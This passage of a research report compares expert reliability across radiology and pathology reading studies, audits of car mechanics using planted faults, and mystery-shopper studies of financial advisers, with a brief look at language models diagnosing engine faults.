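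Other studies found smaller but still noticeable inconsistency. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists twice judged whether 65 lung scans were normal, and each changed between 11 and 21 answers. Readers were more consistent in a 2025 trial of a scan for recurrent prostate cancer, *Imaging Efficacy of [18F]CTT1057 PET/CT in Patients with Biochemically Recurrent Prostate Cancer*. All three readers agreed on 76% of 171 scans. When each reread 19 of them, two changed nothing and the third changed two answers. However, nearly all of those 19 scans were positive, so rereading them was a weak test of consistency.

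Herzog, Elgort and colleagues (2017), in *Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers*, sent a 63-year-old woman with back pain and symptoms of an irritated nerve root to ten MRI centres within three weeks. The ten reports on her lower spine listed 49 different findings. None appeared in all ten reports, only one appeared in nine, and about a third appeared just once. Two of the researchers, both spine specialists, had agreed on a reference list of 25 findings, using scans taken just before and after the ten visits. On average, a report left out 10.9 of the 25 (44%) and included 1.6 that were not on the list.

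One patient is too few to estimate a general error rate for spinal MRI. Each centre also made its own scan, so some of the variation may come from the machines. A radiologist who left out a finding may have seen it and thought it too trivial to mention. The study also had an interested sponsor. Becker's Spine Review's *HSS study underscores consequence of diagnostic errors for lumbar spine conditions* reports that Spreemo Health's Quality Research Institute paid for it, and that Herzog was the institute's executive director. A co-author told Imaging Technology News (2017) that treatment advice for this patient could range from physical therapy to surgery, but the study measured only which findings the radiologists reported.

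*Reliability of surgeon-reported MRI findings to a national spine register* (2025) compared surgeons' entries in a Norwegian register with separate readings of the same MRI scans. Agreement was moderate for a disc bulging into the centre of the spinal canal and for narrowing of the canal, but weak or minimal for most other findings, including worn discs.

### Four hundred thousand mammograms

In England's breast screening programme, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed the decisions on 401,682 women whose readers did not know each other's opinion.

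| | First screening | Later screening |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers would recall | 5,179 | 7,488 |
| Only one would recall | 5,542 | 8,720 |
| Neither would recall | 75,566 | 299,187 |
| Percent agreement | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.62 |

When at least one reader wanted to recall a woman, both did in only 48% of cases at a first screening and 46% at later ones.

Readers agreed much more about women who had cancer. At least one reader wanted to recall 3,931 women who were diagnosed with cancer then or by the end of the next screening round. Both readers wanted to recall 83% of these women, compared with 41% of the women without cancer whom at least one reader wanted to recall. The two readers disagreed about the other 680 women with cancer, so a single reader's decision would have depended on which of the two read the mammogram.

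Readers find first screenings harder than later ones because they have no earlier mammogram for comparison, yet kappa was the same for both. Quinn and colleagues therefore consider kappa an unsuitable measure of agreement in screening.

Individual readers also differ in how many women they recall. Quinn and colleagues classed readers as low if they recalled up to 6% of women at a first screening and as high if they recalled 10% or more. In a 2026 pilot study, *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, average sensitivity was 72% among radiologists with up to ten years in their post and 53% among trainees. Average specificity was 59% among radiologists who read 101 to 200 cases a week and 75% among those who read 20 or fewer. These averages come from small groups reading a test set and have wide margins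 of error.

### Breast and skin biopsies

A biopsy often serves as the reference standard for a scan, but pathologists also disagree about biopsies. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 American pathologists each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from a pool of 240. Overall, 75% of their diagnoses matched those that a panel of three leading specialists had already agreed on.

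| Panel's diagnosis | Matched the panel | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no abnormal cells | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS (cancer cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% |

Before discussing the cases, the panel's three members all agreed on only 75% of them. Their individual diagnoses of atypia matched the panel's final diagnosis 80% of the time. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict patient outcomes any better than the participants' do. The 48% for atypia therefore measures agreement with three respected colleagues, and the true error rate could be higher or lower.

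Participants had some sense of when they might be wrong. They matched the panel on 82% of the slides for which they wanted no second opinion and 63% of those for which they wanted one. The study did not let them get second opinions and gave them only one slide per patient.

A second study, *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), covered moles and melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer. In it, 187 pathologists each diagnosed 48 skin biopsies, and 118 of them saw the same slides again at least eight months later without being told they were the same. The research grew out of Elmore's own biopsy, which three pathologists had interpreted in three ways, from benign to invasive melanoma.

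| Class | Example | Matched expert panel | Same pathologist, second time | Two pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% | 71% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% | 25% |
| III | Melanoma confined to the outer skin | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% | 46% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% | 77% |

The panel column groups slides by the panel's diagnosis, and the last two columns group them by a pathologist's first diagnosis. Overall, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis 67% of the time and matched another pathologist's 55% of the time. Unlike the radiologists at Massachusetts General, they clearly agreed more with themselves than with their colleagues.

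In both studies, agreement was highest at the extremes of each scale. Any ordered scale would produce some of this pattern, since a pathologist can depart from class III in two directions but from class I in only one. But that can't explain all of it, because DCIS is also in the middle of its scale, and 84% of diagnoses of DCIS cases matched the panel's. Pathologists seem to have particular trouble with abnormal cells that may or may not turn into cancer.

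Both studies deliberately included more difficult slides than pathologists normally see. When Elmore and colleagues reweighted their skin results to match the mix in ordinary practice, where 83% of biopsies are class I, they estimated that a panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?*, a review of breast pathology, shows how case selection affects error rates across studies. Pathologists mistook benign tissue for DCIS in 0 to 3.2% of cases when researchers used consecutive, random or stratified samples. When researchers used only cases sent for a second opinion, the rate reached 34% in one study.

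In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues had eight expert pathologists each diagnose the same 792 suspicious skin lesions, taken from patients as they arrived at eight German hospitals. All eight pathologists agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 91%. For melanomas that had not yet invaded deeper tissue, all eight agreed on only 10 of 73.

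The panel's verdict differed from the hospital's original diagnosis in 15% of cases. The rate was under 6% at one hospital and 17 to 19% at the others with enough cases to compare. The hospital with the low rate required two people to confirm every melanoma and routinely used extra tissue stains on doubtful lesions. These practices are a plausible reason for the difference, but Haggenmüller and colleagues did not test this.

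### Failing to see and failing to interpret

Two radiologists may disagree about an image because one didn't notice an abnormality. Brady attributes 60 to 80% of radiologists' errors to missing abnormalities in this way. In the remaining 20 to 40%, the radiologist notices the abnormality but misinterprets it.

Brady summarises Kim and Mansfield's classification of 1,269 errors from case conferences at a US Army medical centre. In 42% of them, the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality. In another 22%, the radiologist found one abnormality and stopped looking for others. A further 7% involved an abnormality outside the area of interest, often on the first or last image of a series. Only 9% were faulty reasoning about an abnormality that the radiologist had seen. In 6%, the radiologist repeated a mistake from an earlier report after relying on it too heavily.

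Small abnormalities are especially easy to miss. In *Automatic longitudinal assessment of brain metastases improves detection of disease progression* (2026), two readers searched brain scans for tumours that had spread from elsewhere in the body. Together they found 353, of which one reader found 96% and the other 83%. The 74 tumours that only one of them found had a median diameter of 3 millimetres. Both percentages are probably too high, because the 353 exclude any tumours that both readers missed.

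Even readers who see the same abnormality may measure it differently. In *Inter- and intra-rater variability of MRI-based lesion size measurements in active surveillance*, also from 2026, radiologists measured prostate lesions in men whose doctors were monitoring the cancer instead of treating it. Measurements of the same lesion often fell both above and below a size that doctors treat as significant, sometimes when the same radiologist measured it twice. The radiologists had chosen different images from the scan or drawn the lesion's edge in different places.

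### How equal skill produces different answers

Experts can also see and understand an image the same way but give different answers, because they require different amounts of evidence before they act. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates this difference in threshold from a difference in skill.

Suppose two radiologists read the same 200 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. Both rate each scan from 1 (almost certainly healthy) to 5 (almost certainly a tumour), and their scores match on every scan.

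| Score | Scans with a tumour | Scans without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 25 | 7 |
| 5 | 40 | 3 |

Reader A recalls patients with a score of 4 or 5, finding 65 of the tumours and raising 10 false alarms. Reader B also recalls those with a score of 3, finding 85 tumours and raising 25 false alarms. They disagree on whether to recall the patient in 35 of the 200 scans, even though their scores matched on every scan.

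The ROC curve shows the false alarm rate along the bottom and the sensitivity up the side, with one point for each possible threshold. Recalling only scores of 5 gives a false alarm rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 40%. Reader A's threshold gives 10% and 65%, reader B's gives 25% and 85%, and recalling everyone with a score of 2 or more gives 50% and 95%. The two readers are at different points on the same curve. A more skilled reader would have a higher curve, because they would find more tumours at the same false alarm rate.

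The area under the curve measures skill regardless of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a tumour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give an area of 0.5 and perfect judgment 1; here it is 0.87. The share of correct answers is much less useful for comparing the two readers, because it depends on how common tumours are. On these 200 scans, reader B is right 80% of the time and reader A 77.5%. But if only 10 of every 1,000 patients had a tumour, reader A would be right about 90% of the time and reader B about 75%.

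van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, measured such a curve during normal work. For each mammogram, 21 Dutch radiologists swiped a point on a tablet to show how suspicious it looked. The area under their average curve was 0.91. They wanted to recall 2.26% of women and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000 readings, out of 7.7 that came to light within two years, a sensitivity of 75%.

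The researchers also estimated that radiologists would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 readings if they flagged one percentage point more of the women, and 0.65 fewer if they flagged one point less. Two radiologists with equal skill but different thresholds, one flagging 1.3% of women and the other 3.3%, would therefore have sensitivities of about two-thirds and 79%.

The best threshold depends not only on skill but also on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a late diagnosis. On the Dutch figures, the stricter threshold spares about 15 women a recall for each cancer it misses, while the looser one recalls about 34 more women for each extra cancer it finds. The Dutch programme aims to recall fewer than 2.5% of women, while two American studies put the best range at 7 to 9% and 12 to 14%. Van der Waal and colleagues caution that the two countries' programmes differ in many other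 ways.

Pathologists' thresholds also differ, and can shift over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-examined old tissue without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the growths that had been called abnormal moles 20 years earlier. Pathologists who specialize in skin are also more likely than general pathologists to call a borderline growth a thin melanoma. Among the eight experts in Haggenmüller and colleagues' study, the share of lesions diagnosed as non-invasive melanoma ranged from 4.7% to 18.6%.

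But different thresholds don't explain all the disagreement. In the English data, pairs of high-recall readers agreed least. If readers ranked mammograms in the same order and differed only in their thresholds, two readers with equally high recall rates would recall the same women. Quinn and colleagues infer that high-recall readers were recalling different extra women, which resembles the pattern noise of umpires who are generous on different pitches.

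### Do the differences change treatment?

Many discrepancies would not change the patient's care. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 reports that trainees had written on call. They judged that 5.6% of the reports contained a discrepancy that would change the patient's care, and 1.8% a major one. A standard scale can keep disagreement small. In *Diagnostic performance and interobserver agreement of O-RADS US v2022* (2026), two ultrasound specialists gave 270 of 282 growths on or near the ovary the same category. Only 3 of their 12 disagreements were between a negative and a positive result.

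Other studies found that disagreements mattered more often. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* describes a study of 1,071 abdominal CT scans that two consultants read in turn. Surgeons judged that the second reader made clinically important changes to 14% of the reports. Brady lists a study of cancer patients' CT scans in which readers disagreed in 31 to 37% of cases and the new reading changed treatment in up to 23%.

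Pathologists' choice of words makes their disagreement look worse than it is. In the skin study, 36 pathologists described a single slide with 18 different diagnostic terms, many of which would have led to the same treatment. Elmore and colleagues therefore grouped the terms into five classes by what a doctor would do next. Disagreements between classes still affect treatment. A class II growth may need a further margin of less than 5 millimetres cut away, whereas a class IV growth needs at least a centimetre. In the breast study, pathologists diagnosed 17% of atypia slides as DCIS, which can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiation.

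The chance that a diagnosis would change also depends on what the first pathologist found. Elmore and colleagues estimate that an expert panel would downgrade 16% of invasive melanoma diagnoses to class I or II, but upgrade only 0.5% of class I and II diagnoses to invasive melanoma.

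## How often do mechanics diagnose a car correctly?

Researchers can test mechanics on a known fault by causing it themselves. This makes mechanics' errors easier to count than those of pathologists, who often can be checked only by a panel of other pathologists. In these audits, researchers loosen a battery cable or disconnect a wire on a car in good condition, take it to a garage and describe the symptom. The share of garages that pass has ranged from 7% to 80%, partly because testers defined a pass differently.

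### Planted faults as a reference standard

A fault that a tester plants in a car is a better reference standard than most of medicine has, because the tester knows the cause before any mechanic gives an opinion. The tester can also recreate the same fault at every garage and check afterwards what each one did. For a test in Dallas, D Magazine had a master mechanic from the city's consumer affairs department tune up a 1978 Chevette and discreetly label its parts, so it could tell whether a garage had replaced any.

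The standard is less reliable for judging whether a repair was unnecessary, because the tester must be sure that the rest of the car was sound. One Canadian garage defended replacing a test car's battery by saying that the battery had no label, so the mechanic had to guess what reading it should give. Testers also tend to plant simple faults, so their results don't show how mechanics handle difficult ones.

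### Credence goods and their three failures

Car repair is a credence good, because the mechanic who says what a car needs also sells the repair, and the owner can't check either. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, describe three ways in which a seller can take advantage of this. Suppose a car won't start because of a loose battery cable:

- **Undertreatment** is a service that doesn't solve the problem. The garage charges for a tune-up and leaves the cable loose.
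- **Overtreatment** is more service than the problem requires. The garage replaces a good battery.
- **Overcharging** is billing for more than the garage did. It tightens the cable and charges for a new battery that it never fitted.

Owners will probably notice undertreatment, because the car still won't start, but overtreatment is much harder to detect. If the real fault is a loose battery cable, a mechanic who replaces the battery also reconnects the cable, so the car starts and the owner concludes that the old battery was to blame.

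Financial advisers paid by commission and some doctors have a similar conflict of interest. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

### What the audits found

*Reader's Digest* ran one of the earliest audits, around 1940. John Patric and Lioy May drove an overhauled Lincoln across the United States. Shortly before each garage, they disconnected a wire to disable half the engine's cylinders, and May asked the mechanic to fix the car. Jesilow, Geis and O'Brien report in *Auto Repair Fraud and Incompetence* that 129 of the 347 garages found the wire at once, fixed it in seconds and charged a reasonable sum or nothing. In *Repairmen May Gyp You*, Riis and Patric count 74 different explanations of the fault, only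 one of them correct.

Another American study measured missed faults and unnecessary work separately. Researchers planted engine and suspension faults in cars, took the cars to 62 randomly selected repair facilities in six cities and inspected them afterwards. They found that 20% of the cars still had the planted fault, and 39% had an unnecessary repair, meaning work on a part that had passed inspection beforehand. The researchers put the chance of at least one of these failures at about 50%, which implies that roughly 9% of cars had both. More than half of the $3,163 spent on repairs was for unnecessary work.

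The economist Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable on his used Subaru, drained some of the coolant, and took the car to 40 garages. He told each garage that the car had failed to start a few times and asked for a thorough inspection, according to the blog post *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012). Mechanics at 27 garages found the loose cable, but only 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive and plainly unnecessary repairs, such as a new starter motor.

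Schneider's published study, also from 2012, covers 91 garage visits with three planted faults: the cable, the coolant and a missing tail light. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that garages missed at least one fault in about 80% of visits and made completely unnecessary repairs in about 30%. Overcharging was rarer. Rasch and Waibel (2015) note in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* that Schneider pooled two studies and found overcharging in 3 of 51 visits, by an average of $32.

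Schneider also tested whether garages treat a potential regular customer better. On some visits he said he was moving away and left packing boxes visible in the car. On others he gave a nearby home address and said he was looking for a regular mechanic. The diagnoses, recommended repairs and repair prices did not differ noticeably. Only the diagnosis fee differed, averaging $37.70 when he presented himself as a potential regular and $59.75 when he said he was moving away. An older test that Jesilow and colleagues describe found that garages cheated a driver more often if she said she was moving the next day.

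German garages did much better. The ADAC, the country's automobile club, planted five faults in members' cars that were due for an inspection: a dead licence plate lamp, a loose exhaust, low coolant, low pressure in the spare tyre and a headlight pointing too low. Rasch and Waibel analysed its tests of 134 garages from 2006 and from 2008 to 2010. On average, the garages found 4.24 of the five faults. Six garages (4.5%) charged for more repairs than they had made. Rasch and Waibel could not tell from the data whether a garage had billed for a more expensive repair than the one it made, so the true rate of overcharging may be higher.

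Canada's Automobile Protection Association loosened a battery cable on two cars and sent them to 19 garages in Calgary. CTV News reports that only six passed, the cheapest of which charged $30. Of the others, four found nothing and did no unnecessary work, three recommended unnecessary repairs, and six carried out unnecessary repairs, with total bills of $171 to $507.

Economists often repeat the claim that more than half of American car repairs are unnecessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer attribute it to a survey by the US Department of Transportation, but *Car Mechanics in the Lab* (Beck, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2014) cites the same estimate as a share of spending, not of repairs. A University of Alabama project had cars inspected before and after repair. Experts judged 25% of the 6,075 repairs unnecessary, accounting for 19% of the total cost. However, the garages knew about the project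 and may have behaved differently as a result.

### Why the results differ so much

The table also includes some smaller American tests. Jesilow and colleagues describe those in Michigan and Wisconsin. Deseret News' *Automotive writer blew lid off U.S. auto repair industry* covers a 33-state tour by the writer Bob Sikorsky. Las Vegas Sun's *Local garages put to 'Hard Copy' test* covers a television programme's test.

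| Test | Planted fault | Garages | Passed | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Disconnected wire | 15 | 7% | Found it and charged nothing |
| Michigan dealers | Defective spark plug wire | 35 | 23% | Replaced it at a fair price and sold nothing unnecessary |
| Wisconsin, 1974 | Unbalanced front tyres | 16 | 25% | Diagnosed it correctly |
| Sikorsky | Loose spark plug wire | 225 | 28% | Diagnosed and repaired it correctly |
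| Calgary | Loose battery cable | 19 | 32% | Fixed it and did nothing unnecessary |
| *Reader's Digest* | Disconnected wire | 347 | 37% | Fixed it at once for a reasonable sum or nothing |
| Schneider's Subaru | Loose battery cable | 40 | 68% | Told the driver about it |
| Six US cities | Engine and suspension faults | 62 | 80% | Repaired it |

The two highest pass rates come from tests that counted only whether the garage found or repaired the planted fault. In four of the other tests, garages could also fail for doing unnecessary work or for what they charged. In Calgary, for instance, a seventh garage found and tightened the cable but failed because it also replaced the ignition switch. If the six-city study had failed every garage that did unnecessary work, its pass rate would have dropped from 80% to about 50%.

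The more faults a car has, the more likely a garage is to miss at least one. German garages found 85% of planted faults, while garages in Schneider's study missed at least one fault in 80% of visits. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of faults and the second is a share of visits. If every German garage had an 85% chance of finding each of the five faults, 44% would find all five and 56% would miss at least one, and the 56% is the figure to compare with Schneider's 80%. The actual scores varied more between garages than this assumes, so the share that found all five was probably higher than 44%.

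The German mechanics also had an easier task. All five faults are on the carmakers' inspection lists, so a mechanic could find them by working through the list. Schneider's mechanics had to work out why the car sometimes didn't start. But that can't be the whole explanation, because they did worse on the coolant than on the cable, and the coolant needed no such reasoning. They probably looked hardest for the cause of the problem Schneider had described, and his general request for a thorough inspection did not make most of them check everything else.

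Some of the spread is due to chance. The Las Vegas test covered only 15 garages, so its result is compatible with a true pass rate of up to about 30%. The Calgary result is compatible with anything from 15% to 54%, and the *Reader's Digest* result with only 32% to 42%. The choice of garages may also matter. Rasch and Waibel kept only 134 of the ADAC's 303 garages, mainly because they needed published accounts, and only incorporated businesses have to publish them. In the *Reader's Digest* test, small garages were more honest than large ones.

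Most of the American tests are decades old, so their pass rates may be a poor guide to garages today. Cars now have computers that record many engine faults, and electric cars have no spark plugs to disconnect. But the age of the tests doesn't explain why the ADAC's results were so much better than Schneider's, since both sets of tests are fairly recent.

### Incompetence, effort and dishonesty

A driver who pays for an unnecessary battery loses the same amount whether the mechanic was mistaken or lying. The distinction matters more when mechanics are compared with an AI that has no parts to sell, because the AI can still make mistakes but has no reason to lie about whether a driver needs a battery. Researchers must therefore decide whether a human baseline should include the effects of sales incentives.

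D Magazine tried to isolate dishonesty by choosing a fault that any mechanic should recognise, but mechanics can make honest mistakes even on easy faults. The owner of one Calgary garage that had replaced a good battery said the mechanic had trusted a faulty electronic tester, which the garage had since replaced. Such explanations are self-serving, and an honest mistake seems less likely at two other garages. One gave the customer old spark plugs that it said were hers. They had about 80,000 kilometres of wear, while the plugs in the test car had done about 1,000. At the other, someone had crossed out "satisfactory" on the battery report and marked it "unsatisfactory".

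Missed faults are more likely than unnecessary repairs to be honest mistakes. A garage has little reason to overlook a missing tail light on purpose, since it could charge for a new one. Unnecessary repairs are harder to interpret. In the Alabama project, owners who fixed their own cars also often made unnecessary repairs, presumably by mistake. Auditors at the GAO, which investigates for the US Congress, blamed repair problems on both a shortage of skilled mechanics and questionable business practices.

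Researchers can measure the effect of incentives by giving every shop the same fault and randomly varying what the customer says. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe an experiment of this kind in 61 Austrian computer repair shops. The researchers disabled a memory module, which produced a clear error message, and told some shops that they needed the bill for an insurance claim. The average bill was €129 at those shops and €70 at the others. About a third of the difference came from unnecessary repairs, which occurred only when the customer mentioned insurance, and most of the rest came from charging for extra hours. Incompetence can't explain the difference, because the shops that heard about the insurance were chosen at random.

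The evidence that incentives affect garages is weaker. Rasch and Waibel note that the garages in Schneider's study were more likely to recommend a repair when they had spare capacity. In the German data, the six garages that overcharged found an average of 3.0 faults, compared with 4.3 for the rest. Less competent garages may also be less honest, but some of the six may have overcharged by mistake, and six garages are too few to tell.

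Beck and colleagues had 96 apprentice mechanics in Austria play a game that required no diagnosis. The mechanics were sellers and university students were customers. Each customer needed either a basic or a full service, with equal probability, and the computer told the seller which. The basic service cost the seller 2 points and the full service 6. Sellers set a price for each, decided which to provide, and could charge for the full service even if they had provided the basic one. Customers knew the prices but not which service they needed. Those who agreed to trade paid whatever the seller charged, and received 10 points if the service was sufficient and none if it wasn't.

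Overtreatment is irrational in this game. A greedy seller would provide the basic service and charge for the full one, saving 4 points. Yet the mechanics gave the full service to customers who needed only the basic one far more often than students did when they played as sellers:

| | Mechanics | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | 61% | 53% |
| Overtreatment | 20% | 6% |
| Overcharging | 72% | 88% |

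Only the difference in overtreatment was statistically significant. It persisted when the rules required sellers to provide a sufficient service (11% versus 2%) and when the rules required them to charge for the service they provided (25% versus 5%).

The mechanics knew what each customer needed, and in the basic game they lost money by providing more. Beck and colleagues suggest they were following a habit from work, where doing too little often has serious consequences and doing too much is hard to detect. If so, some unnecessary repairs come from caution rather than ignorance or greed. But the mechanics overtreated less as the game went on, so some may still have been learning the rules, even though everyone had to answer test questions correctly before starting.

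Mechanics may also miss faults because looking for them takes effort. Jackson and Schneider (2013), in *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships*, studied an American chain of 11 repair shops. At three randomly chosen shops, the owner told mechanics to fill in a checklist as they inspected each car and hand it in. They used the checklists on 33% of cars, and the revenue they generated rose by 20%. When the owner stopped collecting the checklists, the mechanics stopped using them and revenue fell back.

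The mechanics already knew about checklists, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why they didn't use them. Most were paid mainly by commission and kept only about 18% of the revenue they brought in, apparently too little to make the extra inspections worth their time. Raising the commission by one percentage point increased revenue by 12%. The mechanics shifted towards more expensive repairs, but did not make more repairs or work longer hours. Neither result shows whether customers were better off, because the researchers planted no faults and measured revenue, not whether the cars needed the work.

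### Tests of AI on vehicle faults

Little research from 2025 or 2026 seems to address how well AI diagnoses customers' cars. The closest work concerns engineers' test rigs, which connect a car's control electronics to a simulation of the rest of the vehicle. In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, Abboush (2026) trained small open-source language models to recognise six kinds of fault in a petrol engine from written descriptions of its sensor readings. The smallest model, with about two billion parameters, and the largest, with eight billion, were each right 81.6% of the time. Another small model failed to learn the task. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) also concerns test rigs.

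The 81.6% doesn't show that these models are better than the mechanics who found Schneider's loose cable 68% of the time. The models were trained on the six kinds of fault and given descriptions of the sensor readings, while the mechanics had a vague complaint and a whole car to search. Drivers are also more likely to consult a general chatbot than a small model trained on one engine.

For a closer comparison, researchers could give a chatbot Schneider's script and count how often it tells the driver to check the battery cable. The 27 garages out of 40 would be the human baseline for that fault. The low coolant would be a different test, because the chatbot can't look under the bonnet and would have to ask the driver to. The researchers would also need to limit how many causes the chatbot could suggest, since a list of 20 would almost certainly include the right one.

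## How much does financial advice depend on who gives it?

Investors can't reliably judge financial advice by its results, because good advice can lose money and bad advice can make it. Someone who sensibly bought a broad mix of shares in the summer of 2008 lost heavily that autumn, when the bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt and markets crashed. Researchers therefore ask whether advice was sound when the adviser gave it. The economist Antoinette Schoar, in *Middle Class Economics Forum* (2015), argued that the law should do the same, and that a falling market alone should not give clients grounds to sue.

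### Standards that don't depend on luck

Advice is dominated if another option would have been better for every client, whatever their tolerance for risk. One way to give dominated advice is to leave a client's money poorly diversified, with too much of it in a few companies. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar, 2010) gives an example in which investors expect the stock market to earn 6% a year more than a safe deposit, with a standard deviation (the typical swing around the average) of 20%. Shares in one company have the same expected return but a standard deviation of 50%.

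An investor who moves 30% of a market portfolio into that company still expects to earn 6%, but the standard deviation rises to about 24%. The investor could have expected about 7.3% by taking the same risk in the whole market, with borrowed money if necessary. The poor diversification costs about 1.3% a year, or roughly $1,000 on an $80,000 portfolio. Yet on these figures the riskier portfolio would beat the market in about half the years, so last year's return is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

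Advice is also dominated if it recommends paying needless fees. If two funds hold similar shares but one charges a percentage point more each year, investors in the more expensive fund end up with about 13% less after 15 years and 24% less after 30.

A cheap, diversified portfolio can still be wrong for a particular client. Someone who needs the money next year should not have it all in shares. Advice is suitable if it fits the client's goals, time horizon and tolerance for risk. Many portfolios may suit the same client, so researchers can seldom mark a single recommendation as unsuitable, but they can test whether advisers give similar clients similar advice. Tax advice is easier to score because the law usually allows only one correct refund.

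### What advisers in Boston recommended

Mullainathan and colleagues sent trained actors to financial advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008. In 284 visits, the actors asked how to invest retirement savings of about $50,000 or $100,000. Most of the advisers worked on commission.

The researchers randomly assigned each actor one of four sets of savings. Some actors had 30% of their money in an industry that had done well the year before, and wanted to find more like it. Others had 30% in their employer's shares. A third group had a sensible mix of bonds and index funds, which hold all the shares in a market index and charge low fees. The rest had only a cash deposit.

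The table compares the advisers' responses to other clients with their responses to clients who were chasing high returns. The figures are differences in percentage points, adjusted for the client's age and income and the month of the visit. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Client's savings | Visits | Adviser encouraged more of the same | Adviser discouraged it | Adviser recommended active funds |
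|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in a recently successful industry | 103 | Comparison group | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| 30% in employer's shares | 62 | −17 | +11* | −20 |
| Index funds and bonds | 49 | −28 | +40 | +26* |
| Cash deposit | 70 | – | – | +32 |

Advisers were most critical of the best portfolio, which held index funds. They initially reacted positively to it more often than to the return-chasing portfolio, but then urged the client to change it. Across all visits, they recommended index funds 21 times and actively managed funds, whose managers pick shares and charge more for it, 142 times. Switching from index funds to typical active funds would have cost these clients about $500 to $1,000 a year. Advisers who mentioned fees often played them down, for instance by saying that 2% was not much above the industry average.

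Mullainathan and colleagues go too far in concluding that advisers encouraged clients to chase returns. Excluding cash clients, there were 206 visits with a recorded answer, and advisers encouraged more of the same strategy in only 27 of them. Even if all 27 involved return-chasing clients, roughly three-quarters of that group received no such encouragement. The evidence that advisers steered clients away from index funds is much stronger.

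Commissions also don't explain every response. Selling shares in the client's employer would have reduced the client's risk and earned the adviser money, but advisers did not clearly discourage holding these shares more than they discouraged chasing returns. The researchers suggest that advisers feared losing credibility if they criticised a client's employer.

After 200 of the 284 visits, the actors said they would return to the adviser with their own money. They had passed a short test of financial knowledge, so they probably understood more than many real clients. Their satisfaction is to be expected with a credence good, whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after receiving it, so client ratings are a poor substitute for an audit.

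Schoar said in 2015 that advisers with a fiduciary duty, which obliges them to put the client's interests first, had given better and less biased advice than brokers, but she gave no figures. In 2010 she and her co-authors had written that to test the effect of incentives, they would need a larger sample of fee-only advisers.

### Advice to women and men in Hong Kong

In 84 of the Boston visits, the adviser refused to give specific advice until the client moved money to the adviser's firm. Advisers did this more often to women than to men, but comparing the two was not the study's main purpose. *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?* (Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit in Hong Kong designed for that comparison. In 2018 and 2019, male and female actors, all with the same amount to invest for retirement, made 463 visits to 65 local firms.

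The researchers gave the actors scripts that signalled high or low confidence, high or low tolerance for risk, and plans to retire in Hong Kong or possibly abroad. They counted advice as undiversified if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities, such as shares in particular companies, and as home-biased if the adviser recommended only Hong Kong securities. Both kinds of advice expose clients to risks they could avoid without giving up expected returns.

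Advice was undiversified in 38% of all visits and home-biased in 39%. The total includes the 30% of visits in which the adviser recommended nothing specific, which the researchers counted as acceptable. When advisers did make a specific recommendation, it was undiversified about 55% of the time.

The results differed between securities firms and financial planning firms. Securities firms trade on the stock exchange for their clients and keep the whole commission, while financial planners sell a wider range of products and must share their trading commissions with a broker.

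| | Visits | Undiversified advice | Home-biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities firms, men | 191 | 39% | 36% |
| Securities firms, women | 197 | 43% | 43% |
| Financial planners, men | 37 | 14% | 24% |
| Financial planners, women | 38 | 37% | 45% |

Financial planners gave undiversified advice much more often to women (14 of 38 visits) than to men (5 of 37), but the numbers are small. If planners treated women and men alike, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 50. The gap in home-biased advice is less certain, and the differences at securities firms could easily be due to chance.

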